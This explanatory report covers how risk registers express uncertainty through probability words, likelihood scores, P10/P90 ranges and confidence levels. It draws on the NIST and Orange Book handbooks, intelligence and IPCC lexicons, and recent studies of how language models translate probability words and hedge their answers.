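# How AI assistants should report uncertainty in risk registers, P10/P90 ranges and confidence levels

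## What risk managers and decision owners ask for

A risk register is a table of the things that could upset an organisation's plans. Each row describes one risk, with its likelihood, its impact, an owner and a response. Companies, government departments and hospitals keep these tables, and managers use them to decide where money and attention should go. An assistant, meaning a language model that someone uses at work to draft, estimate or advise, may now write the first draft of a row. The row's usefulness depends a good deal on how it expresses uncertainty, and organisations have only a few standard formats for doing so.

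The usual definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It comes from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes how broad this definition is. It covers opportunities as well as losses, whereas safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A hospital needs both definitions, the broad one for a late computer project and the safety one for a wrong dose of medicine. The published edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018, and ISO opened a ballot on a committee draft of the next edition in January 2026.

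### Who writes a register, and what people decide from it

ISO 31000 is a general guideline, so a government handbook is an easier source for the columns of a risk register. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its handbook *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* in December 2025. The template in it has twelve columns: identifier, priority, description, category, likelihood, impact, an exposure rating that combines likelihood and impact, response type, response cost, response description, risk owner and status. NIST designed the template for cybersecurity, but a companion volume, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), says a similar one would work for any type of risk.

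The description column matters because nobody can analyse a vague entry. NIST's example is "I'm worried about floods", which it improves by tracing the risk from a hurricane through a storm surge to damaged file servers and lost revenue. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's handbook, last updated in June 2025, also warns against risks that merely state the opposite of an objective. "Late completion" on its own comes close to that, so a good entry also names a cause.

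Under the Orange Book, the managers who run an activity own its risks, assess them and carry out the response. Specialists monitor that work and pass risk information up and down the organisation, and internal auditors evaluate the whole arrangement. The most senior readers of this information are the board and the accounting officer, the official who signs for the organisation's controls.

The decision owner is the person who accepts, funds or refuses a risk and answers for the result. This may or may not be the risk owner in the register, who manages the risk day to day. A decision owner can avoid a risk by not starting the activity, accept it, take more of it to pursue an opportunity, reduce its likelihood or consequences, or share it through a contract. NIST describes boards that weigh their exposures, set spending ceilings, and then tell executives to continue, accelerate, reduce, delay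 or cancel large initiatives.

Decision owners also work within limits. In NIST's example, an email service should be available for the large majority of the day (the organisation's risk appetite) and never down for more than five minutes in core hours (its risk tolerance). A tolerance is a threshold, so the reader of a register needs to know how likely the outcome is to cross it, which a single middle value doesn't show.

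The handbooks are much less strict about the numbers themselves. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* lets analysts express likelihood in general terms or as a probability or frequency, and an annex includes "sensitivity and confidence levels" as a factor for them to consider. The Orange Book's rule for impact is to rate the worst credible case. NIST instead calculates exposure by multiplying the total loss if the risk occurs by the probability that it will. Two competent people using different handbooks could therefore enter very different amounts for the same risk, and a reader who sees only the amount cannot tell which rule produced it.

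Risk ratings from AI assistants have the same problem. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes a process in which several language-model agents, each taking a technical, organisational, financial or legal viewpoint, list a project's risks. After the lists are merged, each agent scores every risk for probability and impact, either on a scale such as low-medium-high or in a numerical matrix. The result would look like any other register, and a reader couldn't tell what probability a "medium" stood for.

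### The five formats

Organisations write uncertainty down in five main ways.

- A probability word, such as "likely", stands for a chance; some organisations publish a lexicon, an official table that ties each word to a range of percentages.
- A likelihood score puts the risk on a short scale, often 1 to 5 or low to high, and a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood against impact, with faults of its own) then ranks the register.
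- A P10/P90 range gives a low and a high value for a quantity such as cost, usually with a P50 in between.
- A distribution gives all the possible values and how probable they are, generally as a curve or as the output of a simulation.
- A confidence level expresses how sure someone is, though it may refer to a range, to the evidence or to the answer itself.

### A hospital group moves its records

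Suppose a hospital group is moving its patient records to a new computer system. The project manager asks an assistant for a register entry on late completion, defined as missing the go-live date in the group's approved plan. The assistant estimates a 30% chance that the project will be late. If it is late, the extra cost has a P10 of £0.4m, a P50 of £1.1m and a P90 of £3.0m. These figures are invented.

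The project will either be late or not, so a single probability describes that uncertainty. The cost of a delay is a separate uncertainty and needs a distribution, which spreads the probability over all the possible costs. P10, P50 and P90 are quantiles, or points on that distribution. The cost has a 10% chance of being at or below the P10, a 50% chance of being at or below the P50, and a 90% chance of being at or below the P90 (some industries swap P10 and P90). If the project is late, the delay therefore has a 10% chance of costing more than £3.0m and an 80% chance of costing between £0.4m and £3.0m. The range does not cover the 70% chance that the project finishes on time.

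The assistant's answer may also be wrong. It may have worked from a superseded contract or overlooked a hospital that still runs an older system. A reader couldn't detect such a mistake from the 30% or the width of the cost range.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) reports interviews with twelve safety and cybersecurity experts who looked at a complete risk assessment by a customised version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Six said they would not trust it because of inaccuracies, inconsistencies and missing information, and in the survey no participant thought it trustworthy. The study used a small panel and a single model, well behind the best of late 2026, so these proportions are weak evidence about current assistants. The complaints are still instructive because they concern the document rather than the hazards in it, so more careful likelihoods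 would not have answered them.

NIST's template has no column for this kind of doubt. The closest place to record it is the risk detail record, a longer file that accompanies each row, where NIST suggests that organisations document their assumptions. The Orange Book goes further and expects reports to decision-makers to cover the limitations of the evidence.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

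One project cannot show whether 30% was a good estimate of the chance of lateness, because either outcome is consistent with it. Testing the assistant's estimates requires many projects. Suppose the assistant has given each of 100 projects a 30% chance of finishing late. If about 30 finish late, the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If 55 finish late, a sensible reader will take the assistant's next "30%" to mean something more like 55%. Even with calibrated estimates, chance could easily produce 25 or 36 late projects out of 100, and with only ten projects, anything from one to five would be unremarkable.

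*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and observations, so nobody can judge it from a forecast alone. To check its calibration, an organisation has to keep its old estimates and compare them with what happened. Quinn and colleagues say this practice is common in finance but rare in cybersecurity.

Coverage is the same check for ranges: the share of outcomes that actually fell inside them. If the assistant gives a P10 to P90 range for the cost of each of 50 late projects, about 40 of the costs should land inside. If only 25 do, coverage is 50% and the ranges are overconfident, too narrow for the record they earn. (NIST uses "overconfidence" for something else, undue optimism about a risk.)

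A worked example in a guide by Quinn and colleagues unintentionally shows why the check is worth making. An expert estimates the loss from a phishing attack at $35,000 at best, $80,000 at worst and most likely $50,000, which the guide turns into a weighted average of $52,500. Its formula for the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the worst case minus the best case, divided by six. That gives $7,500 and a 68% range of $45,000 to $60,000. However, the guide reports a 68% range of $39,000 to $66,000, which would need a standard deviation of $13,500. Both ranges would carry the same label in a register, and only a record of actual losses could show which of them, if either, was labelled correctly.

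Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 30% of all projects run late, an assistant that writes "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one project from another. Out of 100 projects, a better assistant might give 60 a 10% chance of running late and the other 40 a 60% chance. If six of the 60 and 24 of the 40 run late, this assistant is just as well calibrated, and it has also shown the decision owner which projects are more likely to be late.

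The better assistant also gives sharper forecasts, meaning more concentrated and so more informative ones. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, adopts the statisticians' rule that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. A sharper range is a narrower one. The hospital's range of £0.4m to £3.0m is not very sharp, since the top is seven and a half times the bottom, but a narrower range would be better only if costs still fell inside it as often as they should.

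### What the short versions lose

An assistant asked to be brief might report only "expected cost £1.1m". This misleads because £1.1m is the P50 cost if the project is late, and the most likely outcome, at 70%, is no delay cost. "Expected" is also wrong in the statistical sense of an average over all outcomes. High costs stretch further above £1.1m than low ones fall below it, so the average cost of a late project is higher than the P50. Fitting a lognormal (a common lopsided curve) to the three values puts it near £1.5m. Counting the on-time cases as zero brings the overall average down to about £0.45m. Someone following the Orange Book's worst-credible-case rule might have entered £3.0m.

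The short entry also leaves out the severe outcome, a 3% chance (30% times 10%) that the delay will cost more than £3.0m. And a finance director can't work out from the entry that setting aside exactly £1.1m would be enough in 85% of cases.

Official examples have a similar problem. In their guide, Quinn and colleagues describe a possible attack on a payroll system. Security leaders in a poll put the chance of a successful attack at 50% to 70%, with a mean of 60%. It would cost between $1.7m and $2.4m, most likely $2.0m. The register entry is the mean chance multiplied by the most likely cost, which is $1.2m. Quinn and colleagues add that some specialists find a range more helpful than a single point, and they give $1.02m to $1.44m, which is 60% of each end of the cost range.

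On the guide's own figures, no outcome can fall inside this range, because the loss is zero without a successful attack and at least $1.7m with one. The range also leaves out the spread in the security leaders' views, which would widen it to between $0.85m and $1.68m. Multiplying like this works reasonably well for ranking risks by average loss, but poorly for deciding how much cash to hold.

The entry "30% chance of missing the go-live date; if late, extra cost £0.4m to £3.0m (80% range), P50 £1.1m" is better than "There is some risk of delay", and it fits in the same cell. The vaguer sentence is easier to defend, but it could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and a cost of £20,000 or £20m. A board cannot use it to rank the risk against others, compare it with a tolerance or judge what a response would be worth. Nor can anyone check it afterwards, because it is true whether or not the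 project is late, so an assistant that wrote it in every row would never build up a track record.

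## Probability words and how professionals read them

In March 1951 American intelligence officials issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. In its key sentence, they called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own estimate was about 65%. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

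In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes then putting the same question to the board members who had approved the sentence. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had reviewed the draft together and agreed on the wording, but their estimates of the chance of war still differed by a factor of four because nobody had been required to give a number.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart. Their first version attached odds to eleven phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support or a reader could pick up. The second started from the numbers and had only five steps between impossibility and certainty: "almost certain" (93% ± 6 points), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). The chart was still rough. No phrase covers 15%, and a note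 to readers explains "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", as a chance of about one in four rather than 30%. Some colleagues pinned the chart to the wall and others laughed at it. Kent eventually gave up on printing it in the back of every estimate.

### Where "likely" begins

Official lexicons are now common, but they differ. American intelligence analysts use the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a seven-term scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a research review, reproduces NATO's five-term scale. The table matches each term with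 its nearest equivalent.

| Term | US intelligence (ICD 203) | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 95–99% | no term | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly likely | 80–95% | more than 90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | 66–100% |
| Even chance, about as likely as not | 45–55% | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | 5–20% | less than 10% | 0–10% |
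| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | no term | 0–1% |

"Likely" starts at 55% for American analysts, 60% in NATO and 66% in IPCC reports. A 58% chance is therefore "likely" to an American analyst, an "even chance" in NATO and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The hospital project with a 30% chance of finishing late is "unlikely" to be late on all three scales. If the estimate rose to 35%, the IPCC's term would become "about as likely as not", which a board would surely take more seriously.

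The IPCC's categories also overlap. "Likely" covers probabilities from 66% to 100% and "very likely" covers 90% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both. But most readers would assume that a writer who meant 95% would have chosen the stronger phrase, and would therefore take "likely" to stop at about 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries are "fuzzy", and they tell authors to give a probability range or a full distribution, without the words, when they have enough information.

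In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared the American ranges for probability phrases with those of British Defence Intelligence and found that they differed for every phrase. In the British version, "likely" stopped at 70% and "very likely" began at 75%, so no phrase covered a probability of 72%.

### Putting the percentage beside the word

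A lexicon helps only the readers who look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of presenting one to readers. The 924 participants were members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". After each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the percentage the authors had in mind.

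One group saw only the probability words. A second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, and a third could hover over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets right after the word in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much the participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the lexicon's official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges overlap from 5% to 15%, which is 10 percentage points. Together they span 1% to 20%, which is 19 points, so the score is 10 divided by 19, or 52.6%. Identical ranges score 100%, and ranges that don't touch get a negative score.

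On this measure, the average was 66% with brackets and 32% with no guide. The link and the mouse-over barely helped, with averages of 39% and 40%, largely because people ignored them. Only 47% of the link group ever opened the table, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. Participants who used the link at least once scored 44%, and those who used the mouse-over at least once scored 49%.

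The brackets group had the answer printed in front of them, so some of their advantage was copying. Surprisingly, about 18% of their best estimates still fell outside the range they had just read.

Budescu and colleagues had earlier found similar results with sentences from IPCC reports, in a study that Wintle and colleagues set out to extend. Average consistency with the IPCC's meanings was 40% when the percentages stood in brackets and 27% when readers had a link to the table, which they opened about one time in eight. In another study by Budescu's team, the average reading of "unlikely" was 44% and that of "likely" was 54%, only 10 points apart. The overlapping categories may partly explain the low consistency, and the way the ranges were displayed may also have contributed. Wintle and colleagues point to evidence that readers drift less towards the middle when they see both ends of a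 range, such as 66–100%, than when they see only ">66%".

Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that the overlap score was too strict. Someone who reads "likely" as 60% to 75% is within the official 55% to 80%, yet scores only 60%, because the shared 15 points are divided by the full 25. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability is somewhere in the official range, not that every value in the range is possible. Mandel and Irwin therefore rescored the data using the share of the reader's own range that lay inside the official one. This reader then scores 100%, and the one who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% scores 10 out of 14, or 71%.

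| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The objection is fair, though the new measure is too lenient. It scores a reader who takes "likely" to mean exactly 56% as fully correct even if the analyst meant 79%. The dispute hardly affects the choice of format, because brackets score much better on every measure, but it does affect how worrying the results for words alone are. "Readers get the official meaning a third of the time" would be a bad summary of the 32%, since 59% of the best estimates in that group were inside the official range.

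"Unlikely" was the worst-understood word under both scoring methods. The best estimates for the two negative words varied more than those for the positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 points against 13. This is awkward for risk registers because many entries describe events that probably won't happen.

### Analysts, forecasters and doctors

There is less evidence on how well professionals interpret probability words than on how well the public does, and it gives little reason to think professionals do better.

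Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course to rate how well each of eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) could stand in for each probability phrase. Plotted as a curve, an analyst's ratings for a phrase peak at the preferred meaning, and the width of the curve shows the range of probabilities the phrase can cover. The researchers averaged the analysts' curves for each phrase and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. This produced a lexicon based on how analysts already used the words. They then tested it on 27 British analysts.

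The average peak for "likely" was 69% among the Canadian analysts and 74% among the British, both well within the official American range. For "remote chance", the average peaks were 23% and 17%, far above the official American range of 1% to 5%. The answers varied widely, and because the scale stops at zero, a few high answers can raise the average a lot, so the typical analyst may have been closer to the official range. But some analysts must have taken "remote chance" to mean a probability well above 5%.

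Overall, the British analysts' judgements fell within the American ranges 53% of the time, within their own organisation's ranges 56%, and within those of the lexicon built from the Canadians' answers 79%. It seems easier to base a lexicon on how readers already interpret the words than to train readers to use prescribed ranges, although two groups of about thirty people are a small basis for that conclusion.

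Fitting the lexicon to its readers also has drawbacks. When Ho and colleagues fitted one for climate reports to answers from the American public, "likely" covered 40% to 75%, so an event could be called "likely" even if it probably would not happen. The exercise had only four words and none for the middle of the scale, so "likely" and "unlikely" had to meet somewhere. Readers elsewhere still matched the fitted ranges better than the IPCC's, at 50% against 27% in Britain and 45% against 25% in Australia.

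Analysts don't always use an official lexicon when they have one. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used varied language to express uncertainty, left out some of the standard phrases, and used others differently from the official advice. In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 scale. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with Dhami's findings. An older survey within the intelligence community, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

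Training in probability words helps less than one would hope. Weather forecasters learn to match phrases to numbers, but Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters' translations varied as much as other people's once the context changed. The severity of an event is part of that context. Ho and colleagues give the example of a drug's side effects, where readers may understand "unlikely" differently for an ordinary painkiller and for an experimental treatment of a deadly disease. A risk register lists trivial and catastrophic events together, so readers may take the same word to mean different probabilities in different rows.

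In medicine, the official and ordinary meanings of probability words can differ greatly. Teigen describes a scale recommended by one health authority in which any risk above 1% is "high" and only a risk below 0.01% is "low". Students, and even doctors, put "high risk" at around 40% to 50% and "low risk" at 5% to 10%. A clinician on the hospital group's project board could reasonably call a 5% risk low, while a colleague following the official scale would call it high.

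None of these studies tested corporate risk managers, project sponsors or company directors. Accountants tend to prefer words to numbers, but that doesn't show that they agree on what the words mean. Applying the findings to a company's risk committee therefore means extrapolating from analysts, doctors and the general public. This seems reasonable, because analysts have a lexicon and some training in it, which many committees lack, so those committees probably agree no better than analysts do.

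People who have worked together for years may still read probability words differently. Kent's board had already issued 28 estimates when it discovered that its members disagreed about "serious possibility". An organisation can easily check for this by asking a dozen readers of its risk register to write down, separately, a percentage for each probability word in it.

### Why "possible" has no stable meaning

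ICD 203, NATO and the IPCC all leave "possible" out of their lexicons. The word has at least two ordinary senses. In the logical sense, it covers anything neither certain nor ruled out, including both a 2% chance and a 90% chance. In everyday speech it usually means less than probable, which Kent put at "below 40 or 30 or 20 percent" without choosing one figure.

Specialists have given "possible" meanings of their own. Kent found military attachés using "possibly true" for the middle of a six-point scale, and photo-interpreters using "possible" for what Kent's chart called "probable". British Defence Intelligence used "realistic possibility" for 25% to 50%. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief now proposes 30% to 50% for plain "possible". According to research that Teigen cites, doctors may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. Patients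 often see through this, but those who take the word literally will be misled.

Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when something matters, could happen, and allows no estimate of the odds. They should never modify the word, which rules out "distinct possibility", "just possible" and "serious possibility". The rule depends on readers knowing it, and Kent saw that "possible" would become a weaker signal if analysts also used it for many trivial matters.

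"Possible" is even less informative in a risk register than elsewhere, because every risk listed there is possible. Writing "It is possible that the project will be late" adds nothing to the entry. The same goes for "may", "might" and "could", which Kent listed as synonyms of "possible". Teigen notes that IPCC authors keep using "can" and "could" despite their official likelihood scale.

If nobody has any basis for an estimate, the assistant should say so in the entry. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase is a definite claim that the chance is about even, which would be alarming for most risks in a register.

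### Words that hint at what to do

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still push the reader in opposite directions, a property Teigen calls directionality. "There is a chance" points towards the event happening, while "it is not certain" points towards it not happening. One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to finish a sentence that uses it. People mention a tennis player's strengths when explaining why the player has "a chance" of winning, but mention the opponent's strengths when explaining why it is "uncertain" that the same player will win.

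Two phrases that convey similar probabilities can lead to different decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, participants read about a migraine patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help said they would advise trying it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People put both phrases at a probability of 30% to 35%. In a third group, which received only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

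This was a quick judgement about a hypothetical patient, so the effect could well be smaller on a board deciding a budget. Still, "there is a real chance that the project will be late" and "the project is unlikely to be late" would fit the hospital's 30% equally well. The first sounds like a request for contingency money and the second like reassurance. Kent had noticed the same thing at 30%. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

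Some readers take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen at all. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes research in which people tended to match the word with outcomes that had never occurred, such as an exam grade that no student had received. Jenkins and colleagues then compared four versions of the same message: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". Readers seemed to give the most weight to whichever part came first. Those who saw "unlikely" alone or first tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it, while those who saw the number first gave answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

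Directionality can also carry useful information. Teigen reports that speakers tend to call a 60% chance "probable" when it has risen from 30%, and "not certain" when it has fallen from 90%. A decision owner may well want to know about such a change, but a register can record that the estimate was 90% last quarter, so readers don't have to infer the change from the wording.

### The case for words

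Kent called the colleagues who resisted the chart "poets" and meant it as a criticism. They had a serious argument, though, which later researchers have stated more carefully.

Many risks have no data from which anyone could calculate a probability. Writing "30%" against such a risk suggests a measurement that nobody made, whereas "unlikely" is openly a judgement. Teigen cites Budescu and Wallsten's principle that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the thing estimated, and notes that forecasters can lose credibility by giving an exact figure for something incalculable. Words are also quicker to produce and more natural to say. Kent's "poets" added that readers who think in general impressions will ignore the precision anyway, a point Kent conceded and deplored.

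Writers can avoid the false precision of "31.4%" by writing "about 30%" or "20% to 40%", without resorting to words. A range also shows how imprecise the estimate is, whereas readers have to guess what "unlikely" covers. The writer may mean 20% to 40% while the reader assumes under 10%, and neither will find out. Words are also harder to check against events, which probably protects the writer more than the reader. This fits a pattern Teigen describes, in which people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, although the preference for numbers weakens when the probability is only roughly known.

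Intelligence agencies have tried using numbers. A CIA history of these efforts describes a January 1976 experiment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main series of reports. In a longer trial, from 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit add a score out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, staff resisted at first because numbers would look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgements. Barnes was a manager describing his own reform, so his account is better evidence that the practice can last than that it improved decisions.

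Readers can still misunderstand numbers. Ho and colleagues note that a plain figure can be read as "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly". Participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues who were better with numbers matched the official ranges more closely, so some readers will find percentages less useful than others do. Ho and colleagues recommend giving both the word and the number when the evidence is too weak for numbers alone.

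Mandel and Irwin identify a problem with that compromise. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely [55–80%]", the brackets define the word, but a reader could easily take them as the analyst's own range for this attack. The analyst might believe the probability is 75% to 85%, a range that spans two official categories and that neither "likely" nor "very likely" can express.

Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping probability words and giving only the analyst's own range. They cite their experiment with 1,202 people and the NATO scale, in which readers understood the intended probability better from a range, with or without a word beside it, than from a word alone. Adding a word to the range made no clear difference. With words alone, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%, partly because many people answered 50%, perhaps for lack of a better idea.

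"Unlikely (20–45%)" would therefore be a poor entry in the hospital's register. It follows ICD 203 and uses the bracketed format that did so well in the tests, but it replaces the assistant's estimate of 30% with the range for a whole category. If the organisation's template requires a word, the assistant can write "30% chance of missing the go-live date (unlikely)", which keeps the estimate and puts the number where readers give it the most weight.

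## What a language model means by "likely" and by "70%"

The entry "30% chance of missing the go-live date (unlikely)" can be wrong in two ways. "Unlikely" may be the wrong word for 30%, or 30% may be a bad estimate. Avoiding each mistake takes a different skill. An assistant might use "likely" to mean about 70%, as many readers do, but forecast so badly that the events it calls "likely" happen only 40% of the time. Another might forecast very well but call a 45% chance "very unlikely", which would mislead anyone who reads only the words.

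Researchers usually test one skill or the other, and their results can sound contradictory when someone quotes them side by side.

### Which number goes with which word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what number between 0 and 100 each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", stood for. Every model answered ten times per expression. They compared the answers with human averages from a review by Mosteller and Youtz, which pooled 20 earlier studies.

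The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people do, and "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" came out almost exactly where they should. The biggest difference was over "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also differed most from one another on this word. The human average is a little misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The models' average may reflect the second meaning.

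For most of the other words, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did, both for positive words such as "likely" and "probable" and for negative ones such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The evidence for this general upward shift is good, but the evidence that it is larger for negative words is weak. The gap was about 2 points larger for those words, a difference that was only borderline significant, and not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

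The shift matters because readers will tend to underestimate the probability the model meant to report. If an assistant writes "unlikely" for a chance that most people would describe with a word implying a slightly higher probability, the risk will look a bit smaller in the register than the assistant estimated. For a good outcome, such as "recovery of the costs is likely", the same error makes the reader too pessimistic.

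Asking for an explanation made most models more self-consistent, but it increased the differences between models and did not remove the upward shift. The explanations also revealed some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from OpenAI, once produced an argument that "impossible" meant a 90% chance. Another small OpenAI model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the wording of the prompt would occur in ordinary text.

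Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models could translate from numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number and asked for a word, then in a separate query gave it that word and asked for a number. If a model turns 30% into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 22%, the round-trip error is 8 percentage points. They repeated this 150 times per model. Some error is unavoidable because nobody has a separate word for every percentage. A model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 25 points.

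| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50%. An organisation that uses a cheap model to fill in thousands of register rows should probably worry more about this than the upward shift.

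These results cover only single words outside a sentence and one wording of each prompt. The human averages come from studies much older than the models. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, is no longer among the strongest, though nothing in the results suggests that larger and newer models would do worse.

### What happens when the model uses the word

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge and express their uncertainty in words. They then checked which answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, searches for the value of each phrase that best predicts whether the answers containing it are correct. If an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their values. It also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases towards each other so that rare phrases don't get extreme values.

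For OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the fitted values were very far from the human ones.

| Phrase | Value for people | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The last row is hard to believe, because taken literally it means GPT-4o was never right when it called an answer "likely". VOCAL learned from only 300 questions per dataset, and GPT-4o may have used "likely" in just a few of the answers. The fitted values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same value, which is another sign that individual values aren't very reliable.

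The test on new questions is more convincing. Duan and colleagues measured how often a right answer got a higher value than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, the human values scored 0.41 and the fitted values about 0.6. Someone who read GPT-4o's hedges in the normal way would therefore have sorted its answers slightly worse than by guessing. However, the human values beat guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

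The findings are compatible because Petridis and colleagues asked for the dictionary meaning of a word, while Duan and colleagues checked how often a model's answers were right when it used that word. A building surveyor may define "probably sound" as an 80% chance and still be wrong about half the roofs described that way. With language models, there may also be a selection effect. A model that answers most questions without a hedge will keep "likely" for the ones it finds difficult, and it is often wrong on those.

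If that's right, the fitted value of "likely" depends on the questions as well as on the model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found something similar with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence, regardless of whether its answers were right, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original. They then used the average confidence for each hedge to predict the model's confidence the next time the hedge appeared. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12.

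The ranking of the hedges from weak to strong was more consistent across datasets than their values were, but much of that consistency came from including answers with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, one of the larger open models, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with the unhedged answers and 0.27 without them. The model reliably distinguished being sure from being unsure, but distinguished degrees of doubt much less reliably. A risk team therefore can't assume that an assistant's "likely" means the same probability in its projects as on a trivia quiz.

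### Reading other people's words

Assistants read probability words as well as write them. In the hospital group's case, the supplier might write that a late delivery is "unlikely", and the project manager might ask the assistant to turn that word into a percentage.

According to Petridis and colleagues, a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues found that language models translated probability words into numbers roughly as people do, but gave the same word a higher number in a statement the model treated as true than in one it didn't. People do this too, but the effect was substantially larger in the models. The models tested are now old, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in current ones.

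An assistant with this fault would mix its own estimate into its report of the supplier's. If it expected most hospital computer projects to run late, it might report the supplier's "unlikely" as 40% when the supplier meant 15%. The decision owner would then see one blended number and couldn't tell that the supplier and the assistant disagreed. It's safer for the assistant to quote the supplier's word and give its own estimate separately.

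### Scoring a percentage

Checking a model's percentages requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Counting the right and wrong predictions is not enough because, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different levels of confidence.

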